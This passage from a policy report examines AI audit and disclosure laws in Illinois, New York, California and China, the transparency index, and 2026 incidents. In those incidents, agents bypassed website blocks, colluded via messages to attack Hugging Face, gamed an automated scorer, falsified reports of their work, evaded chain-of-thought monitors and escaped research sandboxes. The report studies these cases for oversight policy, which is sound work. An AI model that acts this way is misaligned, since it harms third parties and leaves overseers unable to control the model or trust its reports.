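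The law does not require the auditor to decide whether the model is safe or the framework is good enough. In the pathogen filter example, the auditor would check whether the company ran the promised tests and whether the filters blocked 99 per cent of requests. She would not have to judge whether 99 per cent was enough, or whether the model had recognised that it was being tested. A company that kept modest promises could therefore receive a better audit result than one that promised more and fell slightly short.

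The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the law. The company may require her to read them on its premises and forbid her to copy them or take notes. The law does not mention access to the model itself. An auditor might argue that she needs to query the model to check a test result, but a company could reply that a compliance audit requires only its records. Records would give her only what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access.

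The company chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment must not depend on the findings. An auditor who hopes to be hired again next year may still be reluctant to write a damaging report. The law requires auditors to be competent and to have experience working with experts in frontier model safety, but does not require them to be licensed.

The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It may remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit.

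The Emergency Management Agency and the attorney general can request access to the report, but they too see it only with the same redactions. Only the company is sure to have the full version, which it must keep for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards. Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports "in the possession of" the two authorities from public requests. The legislators therefore evidently expected officials to obtain some of them, perhaps in a lawsuit, although the section on audits gives officials no right to demand one.

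An official who suspects that a company has used a trade secrecy claim to hide a serious finding may therefore have to begin legal action to find out. Illinois lets the company decide first what to withhold, whereas the Court of Justice left that decision to an authority or a court in Dun & Bradstreet.

California has considered other ways to organise outside checks. The original 2025 version of SB 813 proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, with some protection against lawsuits for developers of certified models. Assembly Bill (AB) 1405 originally proposed requiring AI auditors to enrol with the state. Both proposals address who is fit to do the checking, which the Illinois law leaves largely to the companies.

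### Federal law and the survival of the state laws

A federal statute could override, or *pre-empt*, all three laws. By the end of November 2026, the federal government had tried to do this through an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement. None of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out. The order, which President Donald Trump signed in December 2025, created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Earlier that year the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill.

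The leading bill in the House of Representatives is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the three state laws. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised version in which stricter state laws would remain in force. The full text was not yet public at the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

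Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) think states may still move faster than Congress on technology (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that the National Governors Association has asked Congress to have the federal government oversee national and international risks and let states govern how people use AI in areas they already regulate. That division might leave catastrophic risk, the subject of all three laws, to the federal government.

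The industry's main argument for a single national law is that different state rules are expensive to follow, especially for small companies. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a December debate in which Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, made this argument. The argument is stronger for AI laws in general than for these three, which share most of their wording and place their heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A developer could meet the different incident-reporting deadlines by always reporting within 72 hours.

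A federal law need not be weaker than the state laws. Obernolte and Trahan's earlier discussion draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would have suspended state laws on developing AI models for three years but added powers that the states lack. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, licensed auditors would have examined large developers every six months and judged whether the developers had kept their promises and whether their safeguards were adequate. Federal and state attorneys general could have asked courts for injunctions, which are orders to do or stop doing something. In principle, a court could have used an injunction to halt conduct that broke the law. None of the three state laws expressly allows this for dangerous models.

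The federal government has already used other means to restrict particular models, but it relies on companies' voluntary cooperation to examine new ones. Anthropic's Mythos, which the company released to a limited group in April 2026, could reportedly find thousands of weaknesses in widely used software without human help. On 12 June the government used export controls to block access to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, for people who were not US citizens, according to CSIS. An executive order the same month only invited companies to give officials access to new models before release.

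### Approval before release in China

China's main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. If a public service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. This is legally a filing, but in practice companies wait for the regulator to accept it before they release a chatbot to the public. No American state has a comparable requirement.

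The Measures also let the authorities inspect a service and require its provider to explain where the training data came from and how the algorithm works. If a provider breaks the rules and refuses to correct the problem, the authorities can order it to suspend the service. The state can therefore both obtain information and act on it. Citizens can look up which services have completed the process, but they cannot see the assessments.

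Much of the control concerns what a chatbot says. The Measures forbid content that undermines state power or national unity, and they include more common prohibitions, such as those on discrimination and violence. A regulator needs only black-box access to test for forbidden answers. But as in the EU, a provider can explain its algorithm only as far as its own engineers understand it.

China requires one kind of disclosure directly to the public. Since September 2025, providers there have had to put visible labels on AI-generated content that might mislead people and add hidden labels to the file's metadata. These duties resemble those in Article 50 of the EU AI Act.

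China's stronger powers leave a gap for AI used only inside a company, which California's law partly covers. The Interim Measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a developer could run a powerful model internally without going through China's approval process. In California, a large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such internal use, normally every three months.

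## How disclosure and audit rules have worked in practice

The American state laws on frontier developers are too new to have much of a record, but New York City's Local Law 144 has a longer one. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that a tool will assess them.

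The auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for each sex and ethnic group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) gives the example of a tool that selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 can comply by publishing the figure, though other laws against discrimination still apply. The law relies on applicants to avoid employers with biased tools, which should push employers towards fairer ones.

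### Why a missing audit proves little

A few months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 Cornell University students look for audits and notices from 391 employers. Most of the employers had hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leaned towards professional jobs. The students searched as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. After checking the results and writing to the employers, the researchers had audits from 18 of them and notices from 13.

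The study doesn't show that about 95 per cent of the employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. For example, a company needs no audit if it gives a program's score 40 per cent of the weight in its decisions, an interview 45 per cent and the applicant's CV 15 per cent. If it raises the score's weight to 50 per cent and lowers the interview's to 35, it must have the program audited. Applicants can't see these weights, and each employer decides for itself whether the law applies.

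Someone who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, thinks the law doesn't cover its tool, or has an audit it chose not to publish. Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*. They could count employers that had published something but not those that had broken the law. Of the 26 employers that answered their emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York to comply.

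Employers also have a financial reason to keep a bad result private. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for a violation that lasts a year, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more. In the reports that Wright and colleagues found, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below that level. Some said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

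This is what we would expect if employers had published only the favourable audits, though it doesn't prove that they did. It also means the published ratios are a poor guide to how biased hiring tools are in general.

### What the published audits left out

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over 18 months collecting every audit they could find, and by November 2024 they had 116 audits in 44 reports. At least one group had a ratio below 0.8 in 53 per cent of the audits. This is compatible with the earlier study, because each audit contains many ratios and the later collection was larger.

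Many ratios were also less certain than they looked. In 83 per cent of the audits, the auditor did not know the sex or ethnicity of some applicants. Suppose the example of 100 men and 100 women also included 20 applicants of unknown sex. If all 20 were women the tool rejected, it would have selected 40 of 120 women, and their ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67. If all 20 were women it selected, the ratio would rise to 1.

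Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that gave the number of missing applicants. They found that 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 on the extreme assumption that all the missing applicants belonged to the group in question, and 28 per cent on the milder assumption that they resembled the other applicants.

Some audits contained no evidence about real applicants. The law lets auditors use test data when an employer has too few records, and 16 per cent of the reports used it. In at least one case, the auditor used random numbers as the applicants' scores. Auditors may also pool records from several employers, so a company can publish an audit with very little evidence about its own hiring.

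The law left auditors a lot of discretion. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the city's rules don't specify how auditors should get access to the algorithm, or whether they should examine only the tool or the whole hiring process around it.

### One problem or seventeen

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

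The gap is large, even though potential problems are not proven breaches. Both sets of officials were reading public documents, so secrecy can't explain it. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when deciding whether companies had broken the law.

The department relied mainly on complaints, and according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), it received very few. Applicants may not know that a tool rejected them, and those who do may struggle to reach the right office. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline to ask about hiring tools, the operators misdirected 75 per cent of the calls.

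The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and it has since gained staff and a more aggressive commissioner. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) describes a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists who will help build cases. The biggest case so far concerns pay, not hiring software. In September 2026 the delivery company DoorDash agreed to a $131.5 million settlement, which also requires it to set up a system for workers to send trip details directly to the department. Under Local Law 144, by contrast, the department starts from a summary that the employer publishes.

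Since January 2026, Illinois civil rights law has banned employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring, whether or not they disclose it. Employers must also notify employees when they use AI in hiring decisions, but the state doesn't require bias audits. A rejected applicant may therefore find it hard to get the figures needed to prove a discriminatory effect.

### What AI developers tell the public

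The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best long-running measure of disclosure by companies that build general-purpose models. Its researchers, most of them at American universities, score each company on 100 indicators covering what went into a model (such as data and computing power), the model itself, and what happens after release. A company might earn credit for naming its main sources of training data or explaining how it enforces its usage policy.

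Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, report these results:

| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The rise in 2024 came largely from a change in method. In 2023 the researchers scored companies on information that was already public. In 2024 they asked each company to submit a report, and the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. This suggests that companies were withholding some information only because nobody with influence had asked for it.

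The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the index's website, the researchers added new indicators and raised the standard for several old ones. They also scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney, which tied for last place with 14 points. But the newcomers don't account for the whole fall. Wan and colleagues list six returning companies whose scores dropped by an average of 15.5 points. Amazon lost two points, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37.

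Those six companies also faced a harder test than in 2024, so their lower scores don't prove that they became more secretive. The evidence is clearer for AI21 Labs. In 2024 it published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model, but in 2025 it did not.

The companies in the index generally published test results for their models, but often with too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. None of the 13 adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so outsiders can't tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorised answers.

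IBM's score of 95 shows that a developer can be much more open than most of its competitors. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice scored slightly higher than other companies, but signing was voluntary, so more open companies may have been more willing to sign.

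The index measures what companies disclose, so a company could score well while selling a dangerous model it did not understand. It also can't show how much companies would disclose if the law required it, because most of the 2025 disclosures were voluntary.

### The first year of California's law

California's SB 53 makes some of this disclosure compulsory for frontier developers. In November 2026, a little over a year after Governor Newsom signed the law, Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026) published *Trust but Verify*, a guide to implementing it, for the Carnegie Endowment. They call the law a critical first step, but some important choices remain open, including how detailed a company's safety framework should be and how officials should prioritize incident reports.

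Ziosi and colleagues also think California needs to strengthen the system for evaluating models and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The second concern matters because SB 53 defines a critical incident narrowly. A company that reports nothing may have had no incidents, or it may have had several and decided that none met the definition. Wright and colleagues found much the same problem in New York, where nobody could tell whether a company had broken the law or had decided that the law did not apply.

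The combined figures that the state will publish from 2027 won't show how many incidents a company should have reported. To find out, officials would need to compare the reports with evidence the company did not choose to send, such as an employee's account or the records of a customer who suffered harm.

Some people who worked on the guide have since moved to organisations with an interest in the law. One writer now works at Anthropic, another at California's emergency services office, and one adviser at OpenAI.

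### What an auditor can establish

An audit could supply some of what company disclosures leave out, but how much depends on what the auditor can examine. The table applies Casper and colleagues' categories of access to the earlier example of a company that promised its filters would block 99 per cent of requests for help making a pathogen.

| Access | What the auditor can establish | What remains uncertain |
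|---|---|---|
| **Black-box:** queries only | What share of her own requests gets through | Whether the model would refuse without the filter, and whether unusual wording would defeat both |
| **Grey-box:** for example, the probabilities of possible next words | Which changes in wording bring the model closer to answering | What the model knows but does not reveal |
| **White-box:** weights, gradients and further training | Whether stronger attacks succeed, and whether a little training brings out dangerous knowledge | Whether the company ran the tests it promised |
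| **Outside-the-box:** documents, data and help from staff | Whether the company ran those tests, and what it did about the results | Whether the model now behaves as the records suggest |

An auditor with all four kinds of access could check the company's records and model against each other, but few auditors have had that access. As of January 2024, Casper and colleagues knew only of voluntary outside audits of leading models that relied on black-box access and a limited set of documents. In New York, auditors of hiring software usually work for an employer that rents the software, so neither the auditor nor the employer can examine the vendor's system and training data.

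To prevent leaks, Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could work in secure rooms on the company's premises, under legal agreements that penalise disclosure. They also want every audit report to state the auditor's access and methods.

A regulator could use that information to grade audits. An audit that relied only on queries would receive a low grade, and one that also covered the weights, documents and staff would receive a higher one. A hospital deciding whether to buy the model could then see how much the auditor could check. But a grade based on access alone could give false confidence. In the sandbagging game, auditors who could read activations still misjudged four of the five models. A more useful grade would also reflect how often the auditor's methods find planted faults and how often they wrongly flag sound models.

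An evaluator who worked inside an AI company for months could learn more than one who visited once a year. She could ask engineers why they dropped a test, read drafts that never reached the final report, and see a model change between evaluations. But the company would control her access and could end the arrangement if her findings were inconvenient. She might also become less critical of colleagues she saw every day. A legal right of access and permission to report directly to a regulator would make her less dependent on the company's goodwill.

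### Evidence for a claim of control

A developer can also help show that it has a model under control by writing a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. The developer has to say what it concludes from its test results and why, whereas in a test report it can leave readers to interpret them.

Suppose a developer claims that its coding model will commit undetected sabotage in no more than one task in a million. It argues that the model attempts sabotage in at most one task in 10,000, and that its monitor catches 99 per cent of attempts:

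undetected sabotage = 1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1 in a million

Both numbers need evidence. The developer could measure the monitor's detection rate by planting sabotage in some tasks and counting how many cases the monitor catches. The attempt rate is harder to establish, because the developer probably estimated it from tests that the model might have recognised. If the model attempts sabotage in one of every 100 real tasks, the rate of undetected sabotage is one in 10,000, 100 times the rate the developer claimed.

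An outsider who can read only the conclusion cannot find this error. She would need the test records, an estimate of how often the model suspected a test, and a chance to try sabotage that the monitor's designers had not seen. The developer might have excellent control over the model while keeping all of this private, but the public would have no good reason to believe it without some transparency.

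If a regulator accepts a company's numbers without checking them when deciding whether to permit a release, the company has in effect made the decision, even though the regulator holds the legal authority.

### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

Under both Local Law 144 and the Illinois law on frontier developers, companies choose and pay their own auditors, who may want to be hired again.

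Gerchick and colleagues found that one New York auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published report in which this auditor had failed a tool. Employers might have chosen not to publish failed audits, so readers of the published reports can't tell whether the auditor was lenient.

Other fields provide better evidence that disclosures and audits can be unreliable. Wright and colleagues cite studies of air pollution that found false data from both companies and the third-party auditors who inspected them.

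Auditors' need to protect their reputations is often cited as a safeguard, but it does not always prevent bad audits. Arthur Andersen had a reputation to protect when it approved the accounts of Enron, the energy company at the centre of a famous fraud. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, published in October 2026 by a group that campaigns for AI laws, compares AI auditors with accounting firms and cites Arthur Andersen's collapse after it approved those accounts. That collapse may make other accountants more careful.

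An auditor's reputation takes time to form, and customers have to be able to discover when the auditor was wrong. An accountant's mistake may come to light when the audited company runs out of money, but an AI auditor's reputation will not suffer if she misses a backdoor that nobody ever uses.

According to the Transparency Coalition, California has enacted SB 813 and AB 1405. State officials will convene working groups to develop standards for the organisations that check AI companies, and people and firms will have to register with the state before offering AI audits. Virginia has ordered a study of whether to license auditors, which could lead to a bill in 2027. The Coalition helped shape some of this legislation, so it is not a neutral source.

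A register can keep out people with no relevant skills, and the state might remove an auditor who does poor work, but companies would still pay their own auditors. A state could change that by charging companies a fee and assigning the auditors itself. Companies would probably object that an assigned auditor might know little about their systems, and for now there may be too few qualified auditors for a state to have much choice of whom to assign.

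### Whether disclosure changes what companies do

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that laws requiring disclosure rarely change behaviour. People face far more disclosures than they can read, often don't understand the ones they do read, and may have no better option even when they understand them.

Experience with Local Law 144 supports much of this criticism. Trained students searching for audits found the process slow and frustrating, and most of the documents they collected as possible audits were not audits. None of the reports included enough explanation to help an applicant decide whether to apply. Applicants also can't compare a biased tool with the human recruiter who might replace it, because employers don't have to publish figures on recruiters' bias.

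Research on other notices has had similar results. Wright and colleagues cite an estimate that people would need hundreds of hours a year to read the privacy policies that apply to them. Some disclosures can backfire. Experiments with job advertisements found that equal opportunity and diversity statements can reduce applications from minority candidates.

The criticism is weaker when disclosures are intended for experts. Gerchick and colleagues combined 116 audits, calculated the effect of missing data and identified auditors' dubious methods, none of which an applicant could reasonably be expected to do. The Comptroller's staff found potential breaches that the city had missed. The transparency index's researchers persuaded companies to publish new information by asking detailed questions and comparing the answers.

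These readers would achieve more if legislators designed disclosure for them. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that companies file audits with the enforcement agency in a machine-readable format, and that the agency keep them in one public archive. Some New York employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, which erased the earlier results for anyone who had not saved a copy. A central archive would prevent this and cost little.

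Even with better access, experts may be unable to act on what they find. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement under Local Law 144 when they published, nearly two years after it took effect. The index's researchers can embarrass a company but can't force it to disclose information, and several companies gave them less information in 2025 than in 2024. California's officials can sue a large developer that breaks its published safety plan, but they can't reject a plan for being weak.

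## What the AI incidents of 2026 showed

In 2026, AI agents at several leading companies broke into other organisations' computer systems without being told to. (An *agent* is a model that works through a task in many steps, for instance by running programs and visiting websites.) These break-ins were failures of control, but they are also evidence about transparency, because investigators have since worked out when the companies noticed them, when the companies told anyone, and part of why the agents did it.

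### Who knew, and when

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines when the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an Australian government website, blocked it from some information. The agent got past the blocks and read public and non-public files, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. OpenAI emailed the agency that runs the site 84 days later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

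Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* traces how the breach was reported, using documents that a minister gave parliament in November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, while reviewing old activity. Four weeks later, OpenAI emailed an inbox meant for tips from the public. Staff saw the email the next day, but the prime minister's office did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email was sent.

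| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the victim knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Medicare portal** (OpenAI) | 18 June | By 12 August | OpenAI emailed on 10 September | 24 September |
| **Hugging Face** (OpenAI) | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face discovered the attack itself; OpenAI admitted its role on 20 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face |
| **Test breaches** (Anthropic) | From April | Late July | Unclear | 30 July |
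| **Google's incident** | May | Unclear | Unclear | September, when Google confirmed a press report |

In early August, Meta disclosed a similar case in which a model it was developing hacked another organisation's system after an outside testing company misconfigured a test, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

Anthropic discovered its breaches only because it looked for them. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how, after OpenAI's disclosure in July, the company searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three incidents, and later a fourth. It had held evidence of a break-in for about three months without knowing it. A law requiring companies to disclose what they know would not have helped during those months.

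OpenAI's delay over Medicare had a different cause. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted more facts before contacting anyone. He now thinks it is better to tell people early, even with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

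Waiting for an explanation needlessly delayed disclosure, because a company can tell a victim that something has happened without knowing why. But the victim may then need the company's help to understand what happened. According to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026), Australian officials were not confident that they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September.

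### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

Agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of how well models can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It meant to keep the agents cut off from the internet and from one another.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that the company had several chances to stop it. In May, agents in training began leaving each other messages on an internal service, and an internal team saw some of this activity, as well as forbidden internet access. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to the hacking test but advised that there was no need to stop it. After an outage on 4 July, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the service. Staff took the service offline, fixed several weaknesses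 and allowed tests to resume on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day.

OpenAI's staff could have ended the test at any point, and they had evidence that something was wrong, but they did not understand what it meant. The people in charge of responding to incidents did not realise at the time that the messages between agents mattered. Understanding this would not have required interpretability research, since the agents wrote their messages in human-readable text.

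OpenAI learned of its own role in the attack on Hugging Face almost by accident. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI wrote the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its data was safe. On 20 July, while investigating another alert, OpenAI's staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials. They contacted the company so that it could revoke them, and learned that it had already done so in response to the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

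OpenAI stopped the hacking tests on 20 July, and by 23 July staff had reported that every workload using the same family of models was off. On 29 July they found another version still running. Some members of Congress have responded to the year's incidents by pushing for an "AI Kill Switch" bill, but a legal order to switch a model off works only if the company knows where all the copies are running.

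OpenAI also concludes that the safeguards on its commercial products would have recognised the attack as unsafe. If so, a monitor could have stopped the agents without anyone having to explain their behaviour. But this is OpenAI's own judgement about safeguards that were not running at the time.

### What investigators could explain

OpenAI asked METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, to examine what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

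The trouble began when agents received targets that were impossible to break into by the one route the rules allowed. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets are like this. Agents with these targets looked for ways to cheat, found one another and began to cooperate.

The agents' written reasoning suggested that they had attacked Hugging Face mainly to find information that would help them fool the automated scorer. The attack had at first seemed to be an attempt to steal the answers, as Fortune reported in July. Agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. It made no such check, so they could have received full marks by submitting the answers.

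Investigators probably could not have learned this from a record of the agents' actions alone, since an agent searching private datasets looks much the same whether it is looking for answers or for information about the scorer. Control had failed, but investigators could explain part of what happened because the agents had written so much down.

Their explanation has gaps. To study motive, Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It judged that about 60 per cent mainly wanted to understand the scorer and about 30 per cent mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications carefully and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart. Models' written reasons can also be false, as the experiments with planted hints showed.

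The agents' reasoning also doesn't explain why they were willing to take part. Many recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined to help the others, whom they called "peers". An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some cases, which might explain this. OpenAI's report adds that the company trained the main model involved to be persistent and to work with other agents. Nobody has published a test of this explanation, such as a comparison with a version of the model without this training.

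The investigators could not run such a test themselves. This is how far their access went:

| What they had | What they did not have |
|---|---|
| Six days at OpenAI's offices | The weeks or months that METR thinks a full investigation could take |
| About 1,300 records of agents' work, including their full chains of thought | Any way to question the main model |
| About 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board | Direct access to OpenAI's systems |
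| Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | Permission to examine training, safeguards or OpenAI's response |

OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered, agreed on its seven questions with the investigators, and could remove any non-public information from their report. The investigators took no payment, and they stated that, apart from the redactions they marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they had no power to widen the inquiry. According to The Decoder, a full investigation would also trace the behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the company's remedies address the cause.

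The three investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. They caught the model making errors and adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had lied. Some of the evidence was also unreliable, because in about 7 per cent of the records agents had falsified parts of their accounts of what they had done. All the falsifications the investigators found were small and obvious, but subtler ones would have been harder to spot.

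Anthropic's explanation of its own incidents is less detailed. Fortune (2026) reported that the company described "motivated reasoning" in its Mythos 5 model, which kept assuming that it was in a simulation even after seeing evidence that it was on the live internet. This illustrates the danger that a model may take risks because it mistakes a real setting for a test. The explanation does not identify what in the model's training produced this reasoning.

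### Stopping before anyone knew why

Both companies halted some of their work before they could explain the incidents. Anthropic paused parts of its AI work and has since resumed most of it with new safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

OpenAI immediately paused research in which its leading models could run code or use tools that reach the internet. It later stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted to test its safeguards on smaller runs and "establish more evidence of alignment" before starting the largest one. OpenAI started that run on 28 August, according to its post *Path to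 Astra*. Two days earlier, Wijk and colleagues had published a report that did not determine how training had produced the agents' behaviour.

Another pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October and announced this on 23 October.

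To decide whether it could resume training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. They succeeded in several ways, using flaws OpenAI had not known about. The company fixed these flaws and now trains its leading models without access to the live internet. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that it had found no route out "that agents could trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This does not rule out escapes that take more effort.

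Nobody outside OpenAI has publicly confirmed that the repairs were sufficient. On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

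OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports OpenAI's milder account, that the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done.

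OpenAI could withhold the model without knowing what in the network caused these faults. It also had a safe alternative, because customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra. Recalling a model that hospitals or power companies already relied on would have been harder.

### What it takes to lift a pause

Under its written rules, OpenAI is supposed to halt further development if a model reaches the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability, until it has specified safeguards that meet a matching standard. In October the company released GPT-6.1 Terra, which is at that level, with the protections it had built for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). The rule does not require anyone to explain how the model works, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the standard.

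Such a rule suits a model that is dangerous because people might misuse it. GPT-6.1 Astra, however, did not reliably stay within its instructions, so its developer also needed evidence that a replacement would behave better.

OpenAI released that replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's finding that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, which resembles one of the faults OpenAI had given as a reason for holding back GPT-6.1. It was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, and it showed more evaluation awareness, which makes the similar scores less reassuring. The comparison with GPT-6 Astra doesn't show how far OpenAI had corrected the faults in GPT-6.1.

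Testing alone would have to be very extensive to justify lifting a pause. In July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at about the same time. Suppose a company wants to run 30,000 agents and be 95 per cent confident that, on average, fewer than one will break out. By the 3/*n* rule, it needs about 90,000 tests without a failure:

3 ÷ 90,000 = 1 in 30,000

Even this assumes that agents fail independently, but in July they did not. Of the 533 agents active on the message board as the attack spread, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in, which testing agents one at a time would not have revealed.

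A good explanation of the agents' behaviour could reduce the number of tests needed. If OpenAI established that training agents to collaborate had made them help each other break rules, it could change that training and test the new model in groups. Without such an explanation, it is safer to limit what the models can reach, as OpenAI did when it cut them off from the internet. OpenAI loses some useful training as a result, because its agents can now practise only on stored copies of web pages.

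### Whether American law required a report

California's law, with its 15-day reporting deadline, was the only one of the three state laws on frontier developers in force at the time. The Medicare breach probably fell outside the law's narrow definition of a critical safety incident, because nobody has reported a death or injury, or publicly described the agent deceiving OpenAI to get around its controls. If the breach had counted, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August, two weeks before it emailed Australia. The report would have gone to California's emergency services office, not to the Australian government.

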